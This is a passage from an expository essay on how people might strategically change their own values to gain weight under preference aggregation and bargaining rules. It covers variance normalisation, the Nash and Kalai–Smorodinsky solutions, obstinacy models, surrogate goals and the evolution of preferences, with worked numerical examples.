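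The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord develop the same objection in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids all lying. On her version of utilitarianism, the best possible outcome is as good as ten billion happy lives and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on utilitarianism, so she ought to tell the truth. The second theory has this much influence because it places almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, as either allowed or forbidden.

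### Giving everyone the same spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue instead for *variance normalisation*, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation so that everyone's utilities have the same spread. The standard deviation measures how far all of a person's utilities typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

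Their case for variance normalisation rests on what they call the principle of equal say, which they make precise in two ways. The first starts from the idea that a theory that values all options equally has no say. They treat each theory's values as a point in space, with one dimension for each option, and measure the theory's say by the distance from that point to the nearest point where all options have equal value. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal say have equal variance. The second argument is that a slight rise in confidence in a theory should gain it as much expected value from the resulting decisions as the same rise would gain any other theory. Only variance normalisation achieves this when the gain is measured on the normalised scale.

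Both arguments depend on choices that the authors acknowledge. Measuring distance only by the largest deviation leads back to range normalisation, and another measure leads to a method based on distances from the median. If the second argument counts only how often a theory changes a decision, and not how much the change matters according to that theory, the result is a method based on average differences between options. The authors prefer variance because the most natural version of each argument supports it. They propose the method for comparing both people's utilities and moral theories, but concentrate on moral uncertainty to keep the article focused. Neither argument covers the case of someone who might change her values to suit the normalisation.

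Equal spread still allows one preference to count for a great deal. Take a person who values one option in *n* at 1 and is indifferent among the rest, which she values at 0. Her mean is 1/*n* and her standard deviation is √(*n* − 1)/*n*. Her favourite lies (*n* − 1)/*n* above the mean, which is

((*n* − 1)/*n*) ÷ (√(*n* − 1)/*n*) = √(*n* − 1) standard deviations.

With 101 options, this is 10 standard deviations. Someone who likes half the options equally and is indifferent among the others places each option she likes only 1 standard deviation above her mean.

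With 101 options, the first person prefers her favourite to any other option by 10.1 standard deviations. Someone who likes about half the options prefers an option she likes to one she doesn't by about 2. If several such people all like the same half, and it doesn't include the first person's favourite, six of them would outweigh her, but five would fall just short. Under range normalisation, two would be enough.

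Someone who likes half the options can therefore gain weight by concentrating on the options that could win. If she knows that only two could, she does best to love one, hate the other and feel the same moderate liking for the rest. With *n* options, the gap between the two can then reach √(2*n*), which is 14.2 for 101 options and about seven times as large as before. She gives up her influence over the other 99 options, so the strategy is dangerous if she is wrong about which two could win.

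If she doesn't know what other people want, she may have no reason to change at all. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt found variance normalisation resistant to strategic distortion in some circumstances of this kind, though Armstrong says he did not fully understand the result. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the chance that a person tips the decision from *y* to *x* is proportional to *v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*), the gap in her adopted values. By her original values *u*, her expected gain is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs of options, of

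(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) × (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*)).

This sum is larger the more closely *v* follows *u*. If the variance of *v* is fixed, the sum is largest when *v* is *u* on another scale, so she can't improve on her original values.

The best strategy in the same model is different under range normalisation, where *v* only has to stay between 0 and 1. Ann does best if she comes to value everything above her original average at 1 and everything below it at 0. Her average is 0.625, so she would become fully satisfied with A or M1 and see no value in M2 or B. In this model, range normalisation rewards people for adopting extreme values even when they know nothing about anyone else.

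Ann and Bob do know each other's values, and variance normalisation does not protect them. Its calculations differ, but the payoff table stays the same. M1 still wins if only Ann changes her values, and A and B still tie if both change theirs.

Variance normalisation has another weakness, which is that adding a copy of an existing option can change the result. Armstrong points this out in arguing that range normalisation has the better formal properties. Suppose there are three options. Paul cares only about getting the first and Quentin only about getting the second, so they tie. Now an organiser lists the second option twice, in two colours of ink. Quentin likes two of the four options and prefers each to the first by 2 standard deviations. Paul still likes only one, which he now prefers to the others by 2.3 standard deviations, so he wins. Under range normalisation, both men's preferences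 stay at 1, so they still tie. The formulation of variance normalisation by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues lets options carry different weights, so the two copies could share the weight of one, but someone would have to decide which options count as copies.

How often the rule rescales also matters. A *narrow* method rescales separately for each decision, while a *broad* one, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer, uses a single scale for all the decisions a person might face. Under a narrow method, Cora has full weight in the choice of curtains even if she barely cares about them. Under a broad method, coming to care more about the paint reduces her weight on everything else, so people whose original values cover many subjects lose more by modifying themselves.

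### Averaging lists of priorities

Similar choices about scale arise when people set priorities instead of scoring outcomes. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a stakeholder's values as a list of weights on different criteria. It scales these lists in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. According to the paper, either version can be converted into the other. This is true of one person's list, but the two versions can produce different averages across stakeholders. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of four criteria, and another cares about all four equally. If each list adds up to 1, the first criterion gets 62.5 per cent of the combined weight. If the squares add up to 1, it gets 50 per cent.

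Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study averages of this kind in a population where a majority and a minority may act strategically. Suppose 60 per cent of people care only about speed and 40 per cent only about safety, and the rule scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1. The average puts 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. If the majority came to dislike safety, with weights of about 0.75 on speed and −0.67 on safety, its weight on safety would cancel out the minority's, and the decision would depend on speed alone, as the majority originally wanted. The minority is too small to do the same in reverse. The heart transplant proposal does not allow negative weights, which would rule out this particular change.

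### Helping the worst-off

*Maximin* rules pick the option under which the least satisfied person is as satisfied as possible. Aziz observes that if utilities are not normalised, adding them favours the people whose utilities are scaled up the most, while maximin favours the person whose utilities are scaled down the most. A person therefore gains weight under maximin by becoming harder to satisfy.

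Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake, each person's utility is proportional to their share, and the whole cake is worth 1 to Bob. The table shows how much of the cake Ann gets under three rules. The third rule is the Nash bargaining solution, with no cake for either of them if they fail to agree. It picks the division with the highest product of their utilities.

| Worth of the whole cake to Ann | Highest total | Maximin | Highest product |
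|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Any share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | None | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If the whole cake is worth *a* to Ann, maximin gives her 1/(1 + *a*) of it, because this share makes the two equally satisfied. Halving her enjoyment of cake increases her share from 1/2 to 2/3, which is a gain by her original values. She is worse off than before by her adopted values, because two-thirds of the cake is now worth only 1/3 to her. If she enjoyed cake a hundredth as much as Bob, she would get 99 per cent of it. But she must still enjoy it a little, because if cake were worth nothing to her, no division could make her better off and maximin would rank all divisions equally.

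Range normalisation prevents this by setting the whole cake at 1 for both of them. But with Ann and Bob's four options, combining it with maximin makes the temptation to change values worse. M1 and M2 tie at first, because each leaves the less satisfied person with 0.6. If only Ann changes, M1 wins and she gets 0.9, as under the adding rule. If both change, every option leaves somebody at 0 by their adopted values, so all four tie. A fair draw among them is worth 0.625 to each by their original values, which is more than the 0.6 Bob gets by not changing when Ann does. Each of them therefore does better to change whatever the other does, and both end up with less than their original 0.75. A common refinement breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. It would leave only A and B in the draw and reduce the payoff to 0.5, which would again make it better not to copy someone who has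 already changed.

### Caps on weight

Normalisation limits a person's weight indirectly. A rule can also limit it directly, by capping the number of units that anyone's preference for one option over another can count for. The cap limits the influence of a utility monster, and people who have reached it gain nothing by multiplying their utilities. People below the cap can still gain weight by wanting things more. In a choice between two options, if everyone's preference reaches the cap, the rule becomes a majority vote.

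Caps also affect people who have not changed their values. Suppose ten members of a village hall are choosing between a ramp and new lighting. Joan uses a wheelchair and can't enter without a ramp, so she prefers it by 50 units. The other nine each prefer the lighting by 2 units, or 18 in total. If the unadjusted utilities are added, Joan gets the ramp. Under range normalisation, each member's preference counts equally, so the lighting wins by nine to one. With a cap of 10 units Joan loses by 18 to 10, and with a cap of 20 she wins by 20 to 18.

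But even with the higher cap, her position is weak. If one of the others came to prefer the lighting by 5 units instead of 2, the lighting would win 21 to 20. Without a cap, the nine would have to raise their combined preference from 18 to more than 50. The cap protects the group against extreme intensity, but it also lets smaller changes in values outweigh a strong need.

Whether the cap is fair depends partly on why the preferences are intense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that one might scale down a utility monster's preferences because it seems unfair for one individual to have so much influence. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, considers a monster that begins in massive suffering, and suggests that our intuitions about Nozick's case may then reverse. It seems much less objectionable for others to make sacrifices to relieve great suffering than to give more pleasure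 to someone who is already doing well. A cap based only on intensity treats the two monsters alike. It also treats Joan like someone who has deliberately cultivated an equally strong desire, and whether that desire deserves the same weight is a separate moral question.

The hall could instead exempt certain needs from the cap, such as being able to enter the building. Joan would then get her ramp however strongly the others felt about the lighting. Members could still try to acquire an exempt need, but few would make themselves unable to climb steps in order to get a ramp.

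## Gaining weight by refusing to compromise

Joan could lose the decision about the ramp but had no way to block it, whereas any party to a negotiation can block an agreement. If Ann and Bob can't agree how to divide a cake, neither gets any, so each has to offer the other enough to make agreement worthwhile. Someone who cares little for small shares, or who doesn't mind if the talks fail, may therefore end up with more.

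### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for such cases, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. According to Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, such a rule may be used to predict what rational negotiators will agree on or to guide an arbitrator's recommendation.

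Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It never picks an agreement if a different one would make one party better off without making the other worse off. It treats the parties equally if their situations are the same. Rescaling a party's utilities does not change the rule's choice, and neither does removing an agreement it did not pick.

Suppose a share *x* of the cake is worth *x*ᵃ to Ann, the rest is worth (1 − *x*)ᵇ to Bob, and both of them value breakdown at 0. If *a* and *b* are at most 1, the product *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)ᵇ is largest when *a*/*x* = *b*/(1 − *x*), so Ann gets

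*x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The exponents describe how much the two value part of the cake relative to the whole. If Ann's exponent is 1, she is *risk-neutral*, so half the cake is worth half as much to her as the whole, and she is indifferent between half the cake and a coin toss for all of it. If her exponent is 0.5, she is *risk-averse*, so half the cake is worth 0.71 times as much to her as the whole, and she would settle for a quarter instead of tossing the coin. A higher exponent makes her less willing to compromise, because it lowers the value of every compromise relative to the whole cake.

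If both are risk-neutral, they get half each. If Ann's exponent is 0.5 and Bob's is 1, she gets only a third. At an equal split, moving one hundredth of the cake from Ann to Bob would raise his utility by 2 per cent and lower hers by only 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities would rise. The two percentages become equal when Ann has a third. By making herself risk-neutral, she would raise her share from 1/3 to 1/2, and her utility by her original values from 0.58 to 0.71.

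Kıbrıs reports the general result, proved by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler in 1981, that a party does better under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

Several models of haggling lead to results similar to Nash's solution, even though real negotiators don't multiply utilities. In one by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and the more patient they are, the closer they come to Nash's solution. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), both parties choose how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk of breakdown. The more risk-averse party gets the smaller share.

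### Why a taste for gambling adds little

The formula would give Ann three-quarters of the cake if she went further and adopted an exponent of 3, but it compares only fixed divisions. In Nash's theory the parties can also agree on a lottery. They could replace any fixed share *x* for Ann with a lottery that gives her the whole cake with probability *x* and otherwise gives it to Bob. With an exponent of 3, Ann prefers the lottery to the share, and risk-neutral Bob likes them equally. If she wins with probability *p*, their utilities are *p* and 1 − *p*, and the product is largest when *p* is 1/2.

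So they toss a coin for the cake. With any exponent above 1, Ann gets half of it on average, the same as she would have got by being risk-neutral. If her exponent was originally 0.5, she has raised it too far. By her original values, the coin toss is worth 0.5, less than the 0.58 she would have got by leaving her values alone. Volij and Winter (2002) note in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* that two people who both enjoy risk also end up tossing a coin, however much they enjoy it.

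A risk-averse opponent is easier to exploit. If Bob's exponent is 0.5, a risk-neutral Ann gets 2/3 of the cake. With an exponent of 1.5, she would get 3/4, even if lotteries were possible, because Bob dislikes them too much for one to be worthwhile. If Ann's exponent is 2, a lottery becomes worthwhile. She then gets 8/9 of the cake with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing, so her average share falls back to 2/3.

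This all depends on using one curve to represent both how much Ann enjoys a second slice and how she feels about gambles. Volij and Winter also apply Nash's rule to a theory of choice that separates the two. In that version, if both parties are risk-averse, their degree of risk aversion makes no difference, and a party that already enjoys risk loses by enjoying it more. If this theory describes people better, Ann would have to enjoy small slices less to gain weight, and changing her attitude to gambling would not help her.

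Fear can even be an advantage when the agreement itself is risky, as *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows. Suppose Bob wants Ann to join a venture that is worth 100 dollars to him but might cost her some of her savings, and this risk troubles her as much as losing 20 dollars would. If they split the remaining 80 dollars equally, Bob pays her 60 dollars to take part. If she comes to dread the risk as much as losing 40 dollars, he has to pay her 70. Measured by her original fear, her net gain rises from 40 dollars to 50.

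Osborne finds a different exception in a model where two people hold out against each other and neither knows the other's attitude to risk. In this model, a person may want to seem more risk-averse than he is.

### Minding breakdown less

Ann can also change how she feels about having no agreement. Suppose she and Bob are both risk-neutral, and she comes to see no agreement as just as good as getting 0.4 of the cake. The product is now (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.7. She gets the 0.4 she needs to match having no agreement, plus half of the remaining 0.6. Before the change she would have got 0.5.

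If the talks fail, she gets nothing. By her adopted values, this is as good as getting 0.4 of the cake, but by her original values she has lost the half she could have had. If agreement was certain before she changed her values, the change raises her expected share only if the probability that the talks now fail is below 2/7 (about 29 per cent).

Failure is also more likely, because Ann now turns down any offer below 0.4 and takes risks she would once have avoided. For example, she might have to choose between a certain 0.7 and holding out for 0.85 with a one in four risk of breakdown. Holding out is worth 0.74 by her adopted values, so she now prefers it, but it is worth only 0.64 by her original values.

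Bob can change in the same way. If he too comes to regard breakdown as no worse than 0.4, they split the cake equally again. If their minimum demands add up to more than the whole cake, no agreement is possible. *Pre-bargaining Investment Implies a Pareto Ranking of…* describes a similar waste in a model where people can pay to improve what they get if bargaining fails. In equilibrium everyone spends the same amount, so nobody's relative position changes. They spend more under rules that respond more strongly to the disagreement point.

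Attitudes to breakdown seem to matter more than attitudes to risk in general. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove that for any given bargainer there is another who is tougher against every opponent, yet more cautious about all gambles except those that could end in breakdown or something about as bad. Ann's case with the exponent of 0.5 fits this pattern. If she keeps that exponent but comes to regard breakdown as no worse than a share of 0.4, she gets 0.68 of the cake, whereas becoming risk-neutral would have got her only 0.5. It is also a smaller change in her character, because her choices between gambles over shares of cake stay the same.

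It also matters whether Ann places no value on a compromise or prefers breakdown to it. Suppose she was risk-neutral and comes to see any share below 0.6 as equal to breakdown and any share of 0.6 or more as complete success. If the rule allows only fixed divisions, she gets 0.6. If it also allows lotteries, she gets 0.6 with probability 5/6, and Bob gets the whole cake otherwise. Her average share is then 0.5, so she gains nothing from the change.

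Now suppose she also resents agreeing to less than 0.6 and would rather have no agreement. The lottery then becomes less attractive, because she might have to accept a result she hates. If she hates that result at least half as much as she likes getting 0.6, both measured relative to no agreement, the rule gives her 0.6 for certain, so she does better than if she merely found smaller shares worthless.

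### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 to the last of Nash's conditions. Under Nash's rule, a party can lose when new agreements become possible, even if the other party's best possible outcome stays the same. Their own rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any agreement the other would accept.

If Ann has an exponent of 0.5 and Bob is risk-neutral, this rule gives Ann 0.38 of the cake, and each of them gets 62 per cent of their maximum gain. Ann would still do better to change her values. The table shows her share under both rules when Bob is risk-neutral.

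| Ann's values | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5, breakdown as bad as no cake | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Exponent 1, breakdown as bad as no cake | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponent 0.5, breakdown as good as 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Exponent 1, breakdown as good as 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that greater risk aversion is also a disadvantage under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But if Ann is risk-averse, she starts with a larger share under this rule than under Nash's, so she has less to gain from changing her values. Becoming risk-neutral adds 0.12 to her share, compared with 0.17 under Nash's rule, and no longer minding a breakdown in bargaining adds 0.30, compared with 0.35. If she is already risk-neutral, she has the same amount to gain under both rules.

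### Lying about utilities

Economists first studied these incentives as a problem of lying. In Crawford and Varian (1979), *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, two people declare their utility functions, and an arbitrator uses Nash's rule to divide a single good between them. Everyone knows that both want more of the good, so they can lie only about how much they value partial shares. If they may declare only risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities, each does best to claim to be risk-neutral, whatever the other declares, so they split the good equally.

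If changing one's values has no drawbacks, it has the same effect as pretending to have the new ones, so the same result holds for self-modification. The party who started out more risk-averse benefits, because the other has less risk aversion to give up. If the two started out equally risk-averse, both change and each still gets half.

Someone who has really become risk-neutral, unlike someone who only pretends to be, no longer sees a reason to insure her house, since premiums exceed payouts on average. By her original values, going uninsured may be bad enough to outweigh the benefit of a larger slice of cake.

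With several goods, people can also lie about which they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, compares the results of such lying with honest market trading, in which two people each start with half of every good and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel finds that, with a constraint on how much of each good is available, any allocation this trading produces under their true utilities can also arise as an equilibrium when both people lie. This holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

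This result is harder to apply to people who change their values. Two allocations can be equally good by the declared utilities but not by the true ones, so Sobel lets people also declare how to break ties. A liar can use the tie-break to get the allocation she secretly prefers. Someone who has adopted the declared values no longer prefers either of the tied allocations, and unless she arranged the tie-break beforehand, she may end up with the one she would originally have liked less.

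The restriction to risk-averse and risk-neutral claims also matters. An arbitrator might impose it, but nothing prevents people who bargain on their own from claiming to love risk. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) allows such claims and lets a coin toss decide who gets everything if the declared utilities produce a set of possible agreements that isn't well-behaved enough for Nash's rule. This leads to many equilibria. If Ann's true exponent is 0.5 and Bob is risk-neutral, she may get any share from 1/4, where she is no better off than with the coin toss, to 1/2, where Bob is no better off than with it.

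Whoever can commit first gets to choose the outcome. Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of its declared maximum utility, so if Bob claims that he needs three-quarters of the cake to be half satisfied, Ann must either concede that much or face the coin toss. A false claim is a weak commitment because Bob could withdraw it if Ann refused to give way, whereas he could not simply take back a taste he had really acquired.

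### Pretended and real obstinacy

Bargainers often pretend that they will never accept less than a certain amount. Roger Myerson, in a 1991 textbook, and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), studied why such bluffs can work. In their models, a few people really are obstinate, and everyone else can imitate them. Wolitzky, in the lecture notes *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (2024), calls this "insistent" play and examines who gets the larger share and how much the parties waste trying to get it.

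In Myerson's version, only one party might be obstinate. If offers follow each other quickly, that party gets almost everything an obstinate party would demand, even if it is very unlikely to be obstinate. The other party expects the demands to continue for a long time and sees no point in waiting.

In Abreu and Gul's version, both parties might be obstinate. Suppose Ann and Bob each demand 0.6 of the cake, so whoever gives in gets 0.4. Each month of waiting reduces the value of what each gets by 5 per cent. Each believes there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is really obstinate.

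If Bob waits a month before giving in, he loses 5 per cent of 0.4, which is 0.02. If Ann gives in first, he gains 0.2. He will therefore keep waiting only if the chance that she gives in is at least about 10 per cent a month, and the same is true for her. In equilibrium, both bluff and give in at random at this rate. The longer one of them holds out, the more likely it seems that he or she is not bluffing, and after about 23 months any bluffer has given in. Each bluffer can expect only 0.4, the same as from conceding on the first day, because the rest is lost to delay.

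A small difference in reputation changes this. If Bob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ann is obstinate, and Ann thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that Bob is, then Bob gives in immediately nine times out of ten. Ann can then expect 0.58.

Ann gains by really becoming obstinate only if Bob can see that she has changed. If he can't, he behaves as before. With equal reputations, she then gets about 0.39 by her original values, slightly less than a bluffer's 0.40, because a bluffer eventually gives in if Bob turns out to be obstinate and she never does. If Bob can see the change, he gives in at once unless he is obstinate himself, so she can expect 0.54.

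Real obstinacy helps a negotiator here only if others can recognise it, as with Schelling's buyer and Frank's briefcase owner. If negotiators could see each other's actual values, they could recognise real obstinacy and detect bluffs. This would end manipulation by bluffing but make it more rewarding to become truly obstinate. The next section discusses whether selection favours people born with an obstinate temperament.

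The change also has to last. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies people who try to commit to a proposal without knowing whether the commitment will hold. As both parties' power to commit goes to zero, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's solution that allows one party more bargaining power than the other. Someone whose new stubbornness might give way under pressure is in much the same position as these bargainers.

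### Bargaining rules that discourage threats

So far, breakdown has meant that nobody gets any cake. Often the parties can choose what to do if talks fail, and may choose something because it hurts the other side. *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts by the pseudonymous Diffractor, looks for a bargaining rule that gives people less reason to do this.

The problem is clear in the *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, a rule for people who can pay each other money. The parties choose the actions that bring the highest total, then one pays the other an amount based on how they would do if each tried to beat the other by as much as possible. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If someone acquires an option that he doesn't care about but that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid,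 he can demand $500.

Diffractor traces this to the assumption that having more options never leaves a party worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car happens to have no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If she had a wheel, the opponent could demand that she sometimes swerve. It may make sense to yield to someone who could not act differently, but that doesn't mean we should yield to someone who chose to be dangerous.

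The proposed remedy changes the fallback so that, if talks fail, each party must do what is best for itself given what the other would do. This rules out threats that a party would regret having to carry out. The parties then split the gains from cooperating equally.

Suppose Bob can hire a trumpeter for 10 dollars to play under Ann's window, and Ann would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid the noise. Under the CoCo value she pays Bob 495 dollars, but under the new rule she pays nothing, because Bob would not waste 10 dollars on a trumpeter if there were no deal.

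But now suppose Bob acquires a liking for dawn trumpet music worth 20 dollars to him. If talks failed, he would hire the trumpeter for his own enjoyment and come out 10 dollars ahead. Silence saves the pair 990 dollars, so Bob gets his 10 dollars plus half of 990, and Ann pays him 505. By his original values, the change of taste has gained him 505 dollars. A commenter on the post objects more generally that if the fallback has to be an equilibrium, people have an extra reason to change their preferences before bargaining, to bring the equilibrium closer to the threat they would have liked to make. The commenter doesn't think the argument is very strong, since as far as they know the scheme doesn't encourage honest reporting anyway.

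Another objection is that a party may sensibly adopt a general policy of carrying out its threats because the policy brings good deals, and such a party would not regard its threats as empty. Diffractor also lists two unsolved problems. A game may have many possible fallbacks, and it is unclear how to define them for more than two parties. Even if someone solved both, the remedy would still depend on having accurate information about what people would do if talks failed, and on people not having changed what they want to affect the answer.

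### Surrogate goals

A person facing threats might change her own values to protect herself. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She gives herself a very strong wish that nobody ever make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if he carries out his threat, she survives. The proposal is mainly for advanced AI systems, since people can hardly change their aims this way.

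Suppose Alice pays 30 units in response to nine threats out of ten, and Bob carries out the tenth, doing 100 units of harm to her original aims. She loses an average of 37 units per threat. With the surrogate goal, an executed threat does no harm to those aims, and her average loss falls to 27 units. Bob still gets his money as often as before, so Alice gains without taking anything from him.

This is deliberate, because if her new values made threats less profitable, Bob might want to punish her for adopting them, and to deter her in advance he would have to target her original aims. If they made threats more profitable, she would attract more of them. So the sphere should be about as easy to threaten as her life is. This is difficult to arrange, since it has to hold in every situation and for every possible threatener. If platinum became scarce, for instance, Bob might go back to threatening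 to kill her.

The proposal also works only if Bob believes that Alice has changed, since otherwise he will threaten her life as before, and if he can't gain by combining both threats. The new aim must not interfere with her everyday choices, so it concerns an object that hardly ever occurs. She could also make this aim dormant, so that she minds the sphere only if someone makes it to threaten her, but then she needs a reliable way to tell a threat from an ordinary offer to trade.

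Finally, the new aim has to last. Once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has a reason to protect it by adopting another surrogate, or to get rid of the aim so that nobody can exploit it. Yudkowsky thinks the idea fails partly because of this instability. The post suggests that she could also come to care about keeping her new values, but it leaves open how.

A surrogate goal could also affect Alice's weight under an aggregation rule based on her actual values. If the rule uses range normalisation and includes making the sphere among the possible outcomes, the sphere becomes her worst outcome by far. Her other preferences then shrink in comparison, and she loses weight in every decision unrelated to platinum.

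## How selection can favour preferences that work as commitments

Alice adopted her wish about platinum spheres because she had worked out what it would do for her. But a preference can also benefit its holder without anyone planning it. If stubborn people strike better bargains, and this helps them raise more children or attract more imitators, stubbornness will spread even if no stubborn person has ever calculated its value. Economists have studied this process for several decades, and their models show which preferences leave people better off by some measure other than the preferences themselves. Someone considering changing their own values needs to know this too.

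### The indirect evolutionary approach

Early evolutionary game theorists assumed that each individual had a fixed way of acting and studied which ways of acting would spread. In a 1992 paper, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari instead modelled people as choosing how to act, with evolution working on the preferences that guide their choices. This method is now known as the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2018) describe the paper as particularly influential for later models.

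In a model of this kind, people with fixed preferences usually meet in random pairs, and each sees what the other wants. The two then play an equilibrium of the game that their preferences define, which means that neither would prefer the result of changing only their own action. Their actions give each a material payoff, such as food or money. Preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common, and the process repeats with the new mix of people.

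People act on their preferences, and the material payoffs from those actions determine which preferences spread. Self-modification has the same structure, except that a person selects new values by how well the resulting actions serve their original values.

Güth and Yaari's example was reciprocity, the disposition to return good for good and harm for harm. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) considers people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent the damage. Like Frank's briefcase owner, they can end up better off than people who don't retaliate.

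### Two quarries

Suppose two quarries supply a town with gravel. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, and production costs nothing. Each owner sees what the other wants. If both want only profit, each does best to produce (1 − *q*)/2, where *q* is the other's output. They each end up producing 1/3 and earning 1/9.

Now suppose the first owner also takes pride in the size of her quarry, so she values each unit of output at 1/4 more than its selling price. She produces more than a profit-seeker would. Her rival expects this and cuts back to keep the price from falling too far. She produces 1/2 and he produces 1/4. Her profit is now 1/8, without counting her pride, and his is 1/16.

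| Value placed on a unit of output | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner values output | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111, 0.111 |
| First owner values it at 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125, 0.063 |
| Both value it at 1/5 | 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.080, 0.080 |

An owner whose rival wants only profit earns the most by valuing output at 1/4. If her rival values output at *s*, the best value for her is (1 − *s*)/4. The two owners' values are best replies to each other only when both equal 1/5. Each owner then earns 0.08, less than when both wanted only profit. But an owner who alone went back to wanting only profit would earn even less, 0.071. The townspeople benefit because gravel is cheaper.

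### Why a small distortion pays

The first owner's pride affects her profit in two ways. It makes her produce more than would be best for profit if her rival's output stayed the same, and it makes her rival produce less. When her pride is slight, the first effect is tiny. If she values output at 0.01, she loses 0.000025 when her rival does not react but gains about 0.0011 when he does.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that this is true far beyond quarries. Let *t* be the strength of a distortion, with *t* = 0 for someone who cares only about the material payoff. As *t* rises from 0, the payoff changes at the rate

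(effect of own action on payoff × change in own action) + (effect of other's action on payoff × change in other's action).

The first product is zero because someone who cares only about the payoff has already chosen the action that maximises it, and a slight change from that action barely lowers the payoff. The second product is usually not zero. In the quarry example, each unit that the rival produces reduces the owner's profit by 1/3, and the rival cuts his output by 1/3 for each unit of *t*, so her profit rises at a rate of 1/9.

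Heifetz and his co-authors prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in preferences, some degree of distortion raises a player's material payoff when the opponents' preferences are undistorted. Selection therefore can't bring everyone to care only about the material payoff. The theorem requires that people choose from a continuous range of actions and that payoffs and distortions vary smoothly. It concerns equilibria in which people don't choose at random and don't choose actions at the limit of what is possible. People must also see each other's preferences, and preferences that bring higher average payoffs must spread faster. Selection can work without children, through imitation or by giving successful people a larger share of the interactions.

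"Almost every" allows for exceptions. A distortion brings no advantage if the other person's behaviour doesn't affect the payoff or doesn't change in response to the distortion. The theorem also doesn't determine how strong the surviving distortion will be, or whether it will make people better off as a group. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), gives further conditions under which selection leads to one particular strength from any starting mix that includes every possible strength. If the value placed on output can vary only within fixed limits, the quarries meet these conditions and selection leads to 1/5.

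When people have only a few actions to choose from, the calculus no longer applies, but a commitment can still be an advantage. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people contest something and each can fight or yield. If both fight, each gets −1. If only one fights, that person gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets 2. Two people who care only about these payoffs each fight two times out of three and get 0.67 on average. Someone who loves fighting always fights, and anyone who expects this yields. The first such person in a population can expect almost 4.

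As fighters become more common, they meet each other more often. Selection stops changing their share of the population when it reaches 10/13, and everyone's expected payoff is then only 0.15. The others do as well as the fighters because they avoid fighting them.

### When it pays to be generous

So far, aggressive preferences have won, but in other games generous preferences do better. Suppose two authors are writing a textbook, and good chapters by one make the other's more valuable. An author who puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gets a payoff of *x*(6 − *x*) + 0.8*xy*. If both care only about their own payoff, each puts in 5 and gets 25.

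Now suppose one of them comes to value her co-author's payoff two-thirds as much as her own. She raises her effort to 6.8, and he raises his to 5.7 because her extra work makes his more worthwhile. She gets 25.7 and he gets 32.8. Although he gains far more than she does, generosity spreads because she does better than selfish authors in general, who mostly work with each other and get 25. Once everyone is this generous, each author puts in 9 and gets 37.8. A selfish author among them would get only 32.8.

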